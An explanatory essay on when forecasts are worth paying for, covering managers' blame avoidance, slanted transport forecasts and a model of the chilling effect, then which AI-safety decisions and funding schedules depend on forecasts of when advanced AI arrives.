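A forecast can benefit a whole firm, as when a bank lends more readily to firms with projections, but it can also protect an individual manager. If the plant loses money, a manager who can produce a favourable forecast will probably be penalized less than one who can't. Blame avoidance means making or documenting decisions in a way that limits one's own penalty if they go wrong. It can make a forecast worth buying for the manager even when it is worth nothing to the firm.

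### What the manager stands to lose

The plant earns 60 if demand is high and loses 40 if it is low, and the firm should build it whatever the 70% forecast predicts. Suppose the manager in charge will build it in any case. If demand turns out low, which happens 30% of the time, the manager suffers a private penalty, such as a lost bonus or a damaged reputation. The penalty is 10 if there was no forecast, 4 if a forecast supported building and 15 if a forecast warned against it.

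| Forecast on file | Average penalty when demand is low | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3.0 |
| Independent, right 70% of the time | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 15 = 11.7 | 3.51 |
| From a forecaster who always predicts high demand | 4 | 1.2 |

The manager would most like the compliant forecaster, whose predictions carry no information, and would rather have no forecast than an independent one. If a forecast is equally accurate whether demand will be high or low, the manager wants it only if it is right less than about 55% of the time. The firm pays the fee but gains nothing from any of these forecasts.

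The penalties are invented, and the result depends on a few assumptions about them. One is that the board is lenient towards a manager with a favourable forecast even if that forecaster's predictions are always favourable. A board that knew this would ignore the forecast, and the penalty would go back to 10. Another is that building after a warning brings a much larger penalty than building without a forecast. If the penalty after a warning were also 10, the independent forecast would cut the expected penalty to 2.46, and the manager would want it. The same would be true if the manager could hide an unwelcome forecast.

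The result also assumes that the manager builds whatever the forecast. That makes sense if the manager gains, say, 8 from building, perhaps through a bigger department. After a warning, the chance of low demand is 50%, so the expected penalty is 7.5 and building is still just worthwhile. If the gain were only 5, the manager would cancel after a warning, and the firm would lose 4.2 on average, as it does with any manager who always follows the forecast. This manager would welcome the independent forecast because it provides an excuse to cancel when building looks risky for the manager.

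### How often managers protect themselves

In a defensive decision, someone knowingly passes over the best option for the organization and picks one that is safer for themselves, such as cancelling a plant that the firm ought to build. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average answer was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17% said at least half of theirs were defensive.

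Artinger and colleagues think these figures are conservative, since people tend to under-report such behaviour and some superiors may not have passed on the invitation for fear of what their staff would say. But the question opened with a statement that such decisions are frequent, which could have led managers to report more of them.

Most of the examples managers gave had little to do with forecasts. About a third involved avoiding conflict, such as keeping a senior colleague who was harming the team, and 19% involved giving in to superiors. The survey is therefore good evidence that managers often protect themselves in ways that harm the organization, but it doesn't measure how often they use forecasts to do so. Of the managers who suggested a remedy, 49% wanted more information or more resources, but a lack of either explained only about a fifth of the examples, and better information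 would not help a manager who is avoiding conflict.

Medical tests ordered for fear of lawsuits are a closer parallel to useless forecasts. Studdert and colleagues found in 2005 that 93% of the US physicians they surveyed practised some form of defensive medicine, which includes ordering scans that patients do not need. Fear of lawsuits gives doctors a reason to order tests they would otherwise consider unnecessary, even if they are comfortable with uncertainty. Jackson Healthcare put the cost of defensive medicine at 30% of US health spending, while Mello and colleagues put the cost of overuse from fear of lawsuits at 2 to 3%.

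The survey in Germany also found fewer defensive decisions in teams that responded to failure by looking for causes instead of culprits, though it could not show which led to which. An experiment in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that the working environment matters. The researchers gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organization, who decided more defensively when people in the scenario did not feel safe to take risks or admit mistakes and their leader also lacked authenticity. Using a tool they had developed, the researchers made a first estimate that defensive decisions cost the organization opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue.

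In *The Blame Game*, Hood describes how officials avoid blame through the way they present events, divide up responsibility, and set routines. A commissioned forecast can help with all three. After a failure, a manager can quote it, say that the judgment was the forecaster's, or point to a rule that every project needs one. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble from avoiding it in reaction to trouble. Forecasts mostly belong to the first kind, because a manager has to commission them before the outcome is known.

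### Consultants hired after the decision

Artinger and colleagues give the example of managers who hire a consulting firm after making up their minds, so that they can blame the consultants if the plan fails. *Hired to be fired* similarly argues that top management teams hire consultants partly because consultants are expendable, which makes them useful for pushing through risky changes.

Many people who know the consulting industry think something like this is common. Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, asked 70 academics and 37 current or former consultants whether consultants mainly help managers carry out tough decisions they already want to make, by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy. About this, 64% of the academics and 52% of the consultants agreed. But respondents could agree with more than one view, and 51% of the academics and 79% of the consultants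 also thought consultants make firms more productive.

Bijnens and colleagues used Belgian tax records to follow firms that hired one of ten large strategy consultancies. Over the next five years, value added per worker rose by 3.6% on average compared with similar firms. The firms were not chosen at random, so some of the gain might have happened without the consultants, but the result counts against the idea that consulting fees are usually wasted.

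The gain doesn't show that the clients needed advice. A manager who already knows which unit to close, but won't risk closing it without a consultant's report, could produce the same gain. The owners would then be paying to protect the manager from blame. That might be worth the money to them, as might a forecast that gets a nervous manager to sign a contract.

### Transport forecasts made to win approval

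Promoters of a new railway need a favourable forecast earlier, because without one the government may not fund the line. An article in TR News, the magazine of the US Transportation Research Board, cites the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who wrote that consultants and planners had often "cooked" forecasts to get numbers dramatic enough to win federal money. Brinkman's dissertation, *Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*, which Wachs supervised, describes evidence going back three decades that local officials use biased forecasts to justify decisions they made for unstated reasons.

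*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2013) is the largest early study of how such forecasts turned out. They compared forecast and actual first-year traffic for 27 rail and 183 road projects in 14 countries. On average, rail forecasts were 106% too high, so about half the expected passengers came. Including two German lines that did unusually well against their forecasts lowers the figure to 65%. Road traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average, and large overestimates were about as common as large underestimates. Neither rail nor road forecasts improved over 30 years.

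These forecasts helped win approval and also affected what was built. Planners of Bangkok's Skytrain expected 2.5 times as many passengers as came, so they built platforms that are too long for the trains that now run.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that ordinary uncertainty would produce errors in both directions, as it does for roads, so the one-sided errors for rail suggest intent. They also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects from project managers and researchers. "Deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation for rail but not a main one for roads. These explanations are useful evidence, though a manager who has to explain empty trains has a reason to blame the forecaster.

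Honest optimism could also make forecasts too high. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked on a school curriculum in Israel with a team whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The team ignored this better forecast and finished after eight years. Nobody on the team was trying to win approval or avoid blame.

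Dan Lovallo and Kahneman attributed over-optimistic business plans to honest optimism. Flyvbjerg (2003), in *Delusions of Success*, replied that they had underrated deliberate "cooking" under pressure. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) suggests a compromise in which honest optimism explains most bias in small projects and political motives dominate in large ones. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends comparing a project with similar past projects to correct honest optimism, and increasing transparency and improving incentives to prevent deception.

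Without any optimism or lying, forecasts can also be too high on average for the projects that go ahead. Suppose ten projects are each truly worth 100, and honest forecasters put half of them at 130 and half at 70. A ministry that funds only the projects with forecasts above 100 will get 30 less than forecast from each, and will never find out that it undervalued the other five. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that this happens whenever unbiased but noisy forecasts influence which projects go ahead. They also simulated it with 461 projects that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. When they gave the forecasts random errors of around 40% and selected a tenth of the projects, the forecasts overestimated the selected projects' benefits by almost 30%.

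That is well short of the error in rail forecasts, although passenger numbers are not the same as total benefits, and noisier forecasts or stiffer competition would produce a larger error. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that rail forecasts are worse than road forecasts because rail projects compete harder for funds, which tempts promoters to exaggerate. But harder competition also strengthens the selection effect, so the difference between rail and road is weak evidence of lying. Forecasters' admissions are better evidence, though they don't show how many forecasts were slanted. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deliberate deception occurs, and reject only the claim that the pattern of errors proves it.

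They also show that choosing projects by noisy forecasts works much better than choosing at random. Even exaggerated forecasts can help a ministry choose if every promoter exaggerates by the same proportion, because the ranking of projects stays the same. But some promoters exaggerate more than others, so a good project can lose its funding to a worse one with a more exaggerated forecast.

### When better documentation worsens decisions

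Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2021) show in *The Wrong Kind of Information* that insisting on more accurate forecasts and punishing anyone who ignores them can backfire as a way to stop people from slanting forecasts or hiding behind them.

In their model, an official chooses between a risky project and a safe alternative. The official has a report and private expertise, but a court can later read only the report. Honest officials want the project only if it is likely to succeed, while biased ones want it regardless. If the project fails, the court reads the report and decides whether to punish the official.

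The difficult case is an unfavourable report. An honest official whose own expertise favours going ahead should often do so, while a biased official whose expertise agrees with the report should not. A penalty for failing after an unfavourable report discourages both from going ahead. Kuvalekar and colleagues call its effect on the honest official the chilling effect.

A numerical example shows how a better report can make this worse. Suppose 69% of projects would succeed, and the official's own judgment is right 75% of the time. A success is worth 1 to society and to an honest official, and a failure is worth −1. A biased official gets 1 from the project whether it succeeds or fails. If p is the chance of success, an honest official will approve a project if the penalty for failure is at most p/(1 − p) − 1, while deterring a biased one takes a penalty of at least 1/(1 − p). The table assumes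 that 55% of officials are honest and that the law fixes the best penalty in advance.

| Accuracy of the report | Largest penalty that an honest official will risk when only the report is unfavourable | Smallest penalty that deters a biased official when report and judgment are both unfavourable | Net gain to society per 100 projects considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.37 | 1.26 | 51.0 |
| 78% | 0.90 | 1.21 | 49.7 |
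| 80% | 0.69 | 1.19 | 51.1 |

A penalty of 1.3 deters the biased official without deterring the honest one under the 74% report, but no penalty can do this under the 78% report. An unfavourable report now indicates a higher chance of failure, which further deters the honest official, who dislikes failure as well as the penalty. The best remaining option is a penalty that makes honest officials follow the report against their own judgment, which leaves society worse off than with the less accurate report.

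The harm occurs only within a range of accuracies. At 80% accuracy, the report is good enough to make up for the judgment that honest officials no longer use. In the main model, improving the officials' private expertise never does harm. Kuvalekar and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the chilling effect outweighs the benefits of better information in practice.

In this model, punishing officials for excessive caution would not solve the problem. Biased officials go ahead whenever honest ones do, so an official who declines a project looks more honest than average, and the court does not want to punish them.

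The same reasoning applies wherever someone judges a decision by its outcome and its paperwork. Kuvalekar and colleagues give the example of a chief executive who buys another company partly on a private sense of how well the two will fit. The timid plant manager who cancels after a warning is another case. A board that wants that manager's judgment has to accept that some of it will never be documented.

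### The case for reasons on record

People who spend other people's money should be able to say why, and it is hard to hold them to account if they kept no record. Without a record, a board can judge a manager only by results, which would be unfair to one who built a plant with a 70% chance of success and was unlucky. A board can therefore reasonably be lenient towards a manager who had an honest, favourable forecast. Hood also argues that blame can help to establish who was responsible.

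A forecast on record can also restrain the manager. Suppose the same manager, who gains 8 from building, is considering a second plant that has only a 30% chance of high demand and would lose the firm an expected 10.

| Forecast on file | First plant (70%): manager's expected gain | First plant: firm's expected gain | Second plant (30%): manager's expected gain | Second plant: firm's expected gain |
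|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 30 | 1.0 | −10 |
| Independent, right 70% of the time | 4.49 | 30 | 2.52 | 4.2 |
| Always predicts high demand | 6.8 | 30 | 5.2 | −10 |

Without a forecast, the manager builds the second plant anyway. With an independent forecast on file, the manager finds it too risky to build after a warning and builds only after a favourable forecast. The chance of high demand is then 50%, and the firm should build. The forecast and the penalties are worth 14.2 to the firm, before the fee. This arrangement works only if someone else picks the forecaster, because a manager who could choose would hire the compliant one and build the plant at a loss to the firm.

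Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose safeguards for public works, including independent review of forecasts, comparison with similar past projects and publication of all the documents. Artinger and colleagues would reward managers for a good process instead of a good outcome. But a manager can then satisfy a careless reviewer by putting any forecast on file.

The board could reduce that risk and the chilling effect by agreeing on the decision threshold beforehand. If it has written down the 40% threshold for the first plant, a manager who builds at 50% after a warning has followed the rule and deserves no extra penalty if demand turns out low.

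Checking forecasts against results also helps, but accuracy alone may not distinguish an independent forecaster from one who always predicts high demand. If a firm considers only plants like the first one, both will be right 70% of the time. An auditor has to check whether the forecaster ever warned against building, and whether demand was low more often after those warnings. To do this, the auditor needs records of both the projects the firm built and those it turned down, with an estimate of how the rejected ones would have done.

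## Which decisions depend on when advanced AI arrives

AI timelines are probability estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any mental work as well as a person. They are useful for a decision only if a plausible new estimate would change the best choice. People who work on the risks of advanced AI disagree about how many of their choices depend on which of the disputed dates is right.

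### The case that most choices stay the same

In July 2022 Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued that most of what needs doing is the same over any reasonable range of dates. In his view, AI companies need better ways of assessing risk, rival developers need to coordinate on safety, and governments need competent staff and serious regulation. He accepted that people should act differently if AGI is one year away than if it is a hundred years away, but thought the realistic range was narrower.

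Brundage also gives an example from 2020, when he and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images by 2022 because they knew of projects under way. They were right, but this helped them little because people still had to study each system once it existed, some of the risks were impossible to foresee, and organizations that had ignored the early forecasts still needed persuading. This is one person's experience, from inside a company that was building such systems. The last difficulty also has more to do with the audience than the forecast, which might have been valuable to the organizations that ignored it.

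*AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022) makes a similar argument about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Turning the best current idea into a tested, deployed method would take about 18 months at most. If advanced AI is further away than that, researchers should keep looking for better ideas, and it hardly matters whether they have 10 years or 100. For decisions about training newcomers, the cut-off is about five years.

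This argument names its thresholds, so anyone can check it against newer forecasts. johnswentworth noted that in 2022 most forecasters were very confident that nothing dramatic would happen within 18 months. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. For a researcher who accepts that estimate, the reasoning that made timelines irrelevant in 2022 now makes them relevant.

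Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to replanning itself. *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) argues that an intervention that changes with every forecast update is too fragile to be worth working on. Elmore has seen people drop projects that would have peaked in 2029 for quicker and worse ones, as if work that continued past the median forecast date counted for nothing. These people resemble the loan officers who waited for a useless figure and then acted on it.

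Some evidence on policy supports this view. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while proponents of "AI as normal technology" expect gradual change. Yet in a joint article, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the two camps agree on independent audits, transparency from developers, governments that can track AI progress, and a bar on unmonitored AI self-improvement. The international agreement that Lifland and colleagues recommended in November was already in a plan they published before August, when they expected AI to take longer. Their new forecast led them to press the same proposal more urgently.

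But an intervention that works at any date may not be the best one. Suppose a robust plan is worth 5 whenever AI arrives, and another is worth 10 if it arrives early and 3 if it arrives late. The second plan is better if the chance of early arrival is above about 29%, so the choice between them still depends on the forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which lists it as a mistake to choose the plan that minimizes regret instead of the one with the most impact.

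Timing may matter even for Elmore's proposal, a pause in developing the most advanced AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that campaigning for a pause too early could use up support needed later, when AI is improving fastest. If he is right, a forecast of when progress will speed up is among the most useful things campaigners could have. Elmore thinks campaigns gain influence by using it, which would mean campaigners should start now whatever the forecast.

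### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, is at the long end of the range. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it came, they expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, which implies an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039. These forecasts are only roughly comparable with those of Lifland and colleagues, because the survey's AGI must be commercially available and affordable, and most of the panel must agree that it exists.

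The experts also answered before the evidence that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts in November. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had expected even slower progress. That is a good reason to give less weight to the long end of the forecasts, though predicting the next 18 months well is a different skill from predicting when AGI will arrive.

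Individual forecasters also revise their dates a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers went from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Someone who replanned after each update would have changed plans in April, kept them in August and changed them again in November.

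### Work that takes years to pay off

Suppose a slow project is worth B times as much as the best quick one if it finishes before advanced AI arrives, and nothing otherwise. The slow project is the better choice as long as the chance of AI arriving first is below 1 − 1/B. This threshold is 20% if the slow project is worth 1.25 times as much, 50% if it is worth twice as much and 67% if it is worth three times as much.

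In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord considers whether to write a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI (AI that changes civilization dramatically) within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He should write it unless a quicker project is more than 80% as good. If the book were twice as good as the alternative, it would still be the better choice even if that chance rose from 20% to almost 50%. That would be a large change for one forecaster, but it is smaller than the gap between Ord's forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues.

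A research team choosing between deploying its current method and looking for one twice as good faces the same 50% threshold, applied to the chance that advanced AI arrives during the search. The top of November's 35–65% range is above that threshold, and the experts' figure is far below it.

Career choices are harder because a degree doesn't lose all its value on a single date. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) describes someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's in public policy. The degree would raise their yearly impact by 40% until 2036 and make no difference after that. If they treat a median date at the end of 2033 as a deadline, the options tie, because seven years of work without the degree equal five years at 1.4 times the impact.

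tlevin thinks they should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, and takes rough figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. About 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and the rest later. The degree then wins by 1.4 × 45 = 63 to 60. But tlevin also assumes that work has three times the leverage before 2029, meaning that the same effort makes three times as much difference, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is easier to see what to do. Skipping the degree is then worth 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, and the degree loses badly.

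With that leverage, the share of importance before 2029 would have to fall from 15% to about 7% before the degree became worthwhile. Someone who trusts the expert survey could easily be below that, so the gap between forecasts is large enough to reverse the choice. The leverage figure matters just as much, because at 15% any multiplier above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice, and tlevin admits that the 3 may be quite wrong. The calculation also assumes that students achieve nothing while they study. Elmore disputes this for doctoral students, who have some authority, flexible hours and a campus full of people to organize. A master's student who kept half their usual impact would get 85.5, against 90 without the degree, which is close enough that personal circumstances should probably decide it.

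### Who will be in office

If decisive AI systems arrive before January 2029, the current US administration will handle them. The arrival date makes little difference to what a law should require, but it matters to someone choosing which party to spend years getting to know. Suppose only the party in the White House counts, each party has an even chance of holding it after January 2029, and this person would be twice as effective with Democrats as with Republicans. They would do better working with Democrats unless the chance of such systems arriving before January 2029 is above one third.

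In the distribution that *Broad Timelines* quotes, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that advanced AI would arrive during the current presidential term. Lifland and colleagues have since given a 35–65% chance that it will exist by the start of 2028, before the term ends, and the experts' figure must be well below 20%. Current forecasts therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. A change of about six points in one forecaster's estimate would also be enough to cross it, though Congress, state governments and civil servants who outlast a president would weaken the effect.

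### How much to spend, and when

Shulman's reply to Brundage was about expensive interventions. If a project is useful only when powerful AI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance of that doubles the most a funder should pay for the same result. He mentioned funding a leading AI developer, chip production and US political campaigns, any of which could use billions of dollars a year.

When a project is all or nothing, the decision to fund it depends on the forecast. Suppose backing a developer costs 100 and would be worth 400 if AI arrives within ten years and nothing if it doesn't. Backing it is then worthwhile only if the chance of AI arriving in that time is above 25%. Brundage conceded that such spending was a prominent exception to his argument, but thought it might still shape norms and public attitudes if AI came later. If that influence were worth 60, the threshold would fall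 to about 12%. Lifland and colleagues' estimate is far above both thresholds, while the experts' is somewhere under 20%, so the influence Brundage described could be enough for both groups to favor backing the developer.

Most budgets can grow or shrink by any amount, so the forecast affects only their size. A funder who raises the chance of early arrival from 20% to 25% should pay up to a quarter more for each result, but need not drop any programme. Buying up chips is different because the effect wears off. johnswentworth guessed that chip makers would raise prices within months and output within about two years, and that new firms would enter within about five. The plan therefore makes sense only if AI is likely within about five years, and moving the forecast from 30 years to 100 would not change the decision.

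A foundation must also decide when to spend. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that money is hard to use well if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, because there would be too few trained people to hire. But resources growing at 10% a year more than double in eight years. If each dollar did as much good then as now, the foundation should wait unless AI has more than about a 53% chance of arriving within those eight years. Forethought expects other funders to have taken many of the best opportunities by then, which lowers the threshold. The foundation can also spread its grants over the period, so the forecast would mostly change how fast it spends.

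Forethought estimates that preventing an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes automated in 2035 than in 2027, because society would be better prepared for everything else. People who can work on the problem directly and think the two dates equally likely should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in that case. Forethought thinks many experienced researchers and policymakers could.

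The same note covers several smaller choices:

| Choice | If AI research is automated by 2027 | If it takes until 2035 or 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in today's leading AI companies | More attractive | Less attractive, since rivals may overtake them or valuations may crash |
| Outreach to school and college students | Little time to pay off | More valuable |
| Backing candidates for state or junior national office | Little time to pay off | More valuable, because they may rise to higher office |
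| Building an AI safety community in China | Less valuable | More valuable, because it takes time and China is more likely to lead |
| Writing detailed plans around existing safety techniques | More valuable | Less valuable |

The decision in each row switches at a date between 2027 and 2035, well inside the gap between Lifland and colleagues' forecast and the expert survey's. Moving a forecast from 2035 to 2045 would affect most of these decisions only slightly.

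### Whether today's safety research will still apply

Daniel Paleka, replying to johnswentworth, pointed out that the first dangerous AI is more likely to resemble current models if it arrives within ten years than in ten to thirty. Research into how today's models work internally could fail completely on a different design. A researcher whose forecast moved from 5 years to 25 could therefore have reason to switch to more general questions, and current forecasts differ by that much.

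johnswentworth agreed that the design matters, but said researchers should forecast the design directly. The date is only a clue to it. Adam Jermyn replied that the date carries information of its own. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take much longer, and researchers would have time to invent designs that nobody can build today. Both points can be right. Someone who already knows which design will come first learns nothing useful for this choice from the date, but nobody knows that yet, and a date estimate is often easier to find.

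### Planning over a whole distribution

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with a one in ten chance that it arrives within three years and a one in ten chance that it takes more than a hundred years. In *Broad Timelines* he argues that informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow range, and that planning only for the median year ignores most of what a forecaster believes. He says governments should prepare for early arrival, while the smaller community already working on AI risk should also keep some long projects going, because the leading companies, technologies and politics may be different if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035.

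Most updates matter less when the distribution of arrival dates is wide. In a lognormal distribution (a standard skewed curve) fitted to Ord's median and his three-year figure, moving the median from 2038 to 2036 raises the chance of arrival within five years only from about 21% to 26%. That is still well below the 50% threshold for the book that is twice as good as its alternative. Someone who treated the median as a deadline might have cancelled the book because of the same two-year shift.

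Greenblatt accepted much of this in a reply to *Broad Timelines* but still thought most people should focus on early arrival. He put the chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years at 50%. He also thought that work aimed at early dates has more leverage and remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. This makes a long-range forecast less important, since even someone with a wide distribution over arrival dates would plan for early arrival by default. However, whether work aimed at early dates remains useful depends on the work. A safety test for current models may well be useful later, but rushing to influence one administration could leave someone poorly placed with the next.

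Others criticized the distribution itself. One critic replied that Ord should have narrowed it, and another that his examples of transformative AI, such as the ability to take over the world and a doubling of the pace of technological progress, could arrive years apart. The second objection matters more for decisions because a foundation worried about mass unemployment and a laboratory worried about losing control of its models may need different dates. A single distribution for "transformative AI" could mislead one of them.

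In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived, as a compromise between what is likely and where work has the most leverage. On the curve fitted to Ord's figures, that date is about 2033. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic, and thinks people at AI companies should plan for earlier dates and high-school students for later ones, even if they share the same forecast. If a forecast rose from 21% to 26%, a funder with a hundred grants could respond by moving perhaps five of them. A student choosing one career can't divide it that way, so the same update matters only if they were already close to switching.

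## Calculating what better AI timelines would be worth

It is hard to see how much forecasts help a funder who shifts a few grants after each new one, because the funder never makes one big decision. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) tried to calculate the benefit for a hypothetical funder who controls all the money meant for reducing the risks of advanced AI and has to decide how fast to spend it.

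### The funder's problem

Cook used a model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). The funder starts with $4 billion and each year divides it between research on making AI safe, influence over the people who develop it, and savings. Savings grow by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run. Spending has steeply diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget produces only 1.23 times as much progress. Influence has a half-life of about 2.8 years. A funder who spends too early may have lost much of that influence by the time AGI arrives, and one who saves too long may still have money unspent.

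Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and better preparation raises the chance that AGI goes well. The funder picks the spending schedule with the highest utility:

utility = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate of 2% a year, mainly to account for the chance that another disaster makes the work pointless. At that rate, a success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as a success in 2022. Utility is therefore a discounted probability of success.

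The best spending schedule depends heavily on the forecast, at least for nearer dates. When Cook and Corlouer assumed that making AI safe is moderately difficult, the best average spending rate over the 2020s was about 30% of the funder's money a year for a median AGI date of 2030, 12% for 2040 and 10% for 2050.

### The cost of being certain and wrong

Cook compared two timelines. Timeline A has a median of 2027 and puts half the probability between 2025 and 2030. Timeline B, which was then the community forecast on the website Metaculus, has a median of 2039 and puts half the probability between 2030 and 2060. Cook worked out the best schedule for each, then the utility of following it if the other timeline was true.

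| True timeline | Utility of A's schedule | Utility of B's schedule | Gain from using the right schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (median 2027) | 0.213 | 0.178 | 20% |
| B (median 2039) | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

Cook's summary gives 40% and 20% for these gains, but the utilities in the worked example support the figures in the table.

A funder does worse by wrongly expecting AGI soon than by wrongly expecting it late, probably because it can't get back money spent in the first few years. Cook found the largest gains from better timelines when AI safety is hard and the funder is mistakenly confident that AGI will arrive early. When safety is easy, the funder does fairly well on any spending schedule.

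Cook found little or no gain from adjusting the schedule when the probability the funder gives A changes by less than 10 percentage points, and very little gain even when it goes from 40% to 60%. A small change in probability usually calls for a small change in spending, and a schedule close to the best one does almost as well.

### What the answer is worth before anyone knows it

The gains of 20% and 35% go to someone who was certain but wrong, and then found out. A funder deciding whether to pay for better timelines doesn't yet know whether their current ones are wrong, so they need the expected value of perfect information, which is the most that any forecast on the question could be worth to them. Cook doesn't calculate this, but it follows from the four utilities.

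Let p be the funder's credence in A. A's schedule has an expected utility of 0.213p + 0.127(1 − p), and B's has 0.178p + 0.172(1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 56%, which is the funder's decision threshold. At even odds the funder should follow B's schedule, which has an expected utility of 0.175. If someone could tell them which timeline is right, they would get 0.213 half the time and 0.172 the other half, for an average of 0.1925. Knowing the right timeline is therefore worth 0.0175, a gain of 10%.

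| Credence in A | Better schedule | Expected utility without the answer | Expected utility with the answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | B | 0.173 | 0.176 | 2% |
| 25% | B | 0.174 | 0.182 | 5% |
| 50% | B | 0.175 | 0.193 | 10% |
| 56% | either | 0.175 | 0.195 | 11% |
| 75% | A | 0.192 | 0.203 | 6% |
| 90% | A | 0.204 | 0.209 | 2% |

The gain from better timelines is at most about 11%, and only a funder close to the threshold would gain that much. This is less than the gain from correcting a mistake because the answer often confirms the schedule the funder would have followed anyway, as it does half the time at even odds.

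The true figure is lower still, because the table includes only A's schedule and B's. An unsure funder can follow a schedule designed for both possibilities, spending some money early and holding back the rest in case AGI takes longer. That does at least as well as the better of A's and B's schedules, so knowing the answer adds less.

A funder who is certain of timeline A expects to gain nothing from learning which timeline is correct, although they lose the most if they are wrong. Someone who thinks the two timelines are equally likely would expect the answer to raise that funder's utility by 13%, from 0.170 to 0.1925. The people who would benefit most from better timelines may therefore be the least willing to pay for them.

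Real research on timelines doesn't give a definite answer. Cook gives the example of a person with 60% credence in A who expects that more thought will leave them at 60% with probability 1/4, lower them to 20% with probability 1/4, or raise them to 80% with probability 1/2. A's schedule is better at both 60% and 80%, so only the drop to 20% would change the plan. The thinking is worth about 4%, compared with 10% for a definite answer. Someone who expected to end up between 57% and 65% would gain nothing from choosing again between these two schedules.

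Cook repeated the comparison with a model about people instead of money. At any time, a team can either build capacity, for instance by training and hiring, or "crunch", using up capacity on work that directly reduces the risk. Correcting a mistaken certainty gains 18% if A is true and 45% if B is. But learning the answer is still worth at most about 12%, and about 6% at even odds.

### A small percentage of a large budget

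When Cook and Corlouer ran their model with different starting sums, 10% more money raised utility by about 5%, and 50% more raised it by about 22%. On that scale, a 10% gain in utility is worth about as much to this funder as a fifth more money, or over $800 million, and even the 4% gain from an inconclusive inquiry is worth over $300 million. These conversions are rough, since the runs with different sums did not use Cook's two timelines. Still, a funder like this should be willing to pay a forecaster far more than any forecaster is likely to charge.

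However, a real funder could gain more without any forecast. Cook and Corlouer estimated that the people funding this work were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. Compared with spending a steady 2% a year on research and 2% on influence, the best schedule did 39% better if the median date was 2030, 15% better if it was 2040 and 12% better if it was 2050. A funder spending 3% or less should spend more under all three forecasts. Cook also notes that the case for faster spending did not depend on how likely anyone thought an early arrival was.

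The choice of model matters at least as much as the timeline. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an earlier model of the same problem, the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it ranges from 5% to 35%. A funder who doesn't know which model to trust might learn more by comparing the models' assumptions than by asking for another timeline forecast.

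Those assumptions are shaky. The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook admits to spending no more than five minutes thinking about some of them. The $4 billion was at most 15% of a wealth estimate, and Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up over half of that estimate. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after the paper came out. The 11% ceiling should be treated as a rough estimate.

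### What the ceiling leaves out

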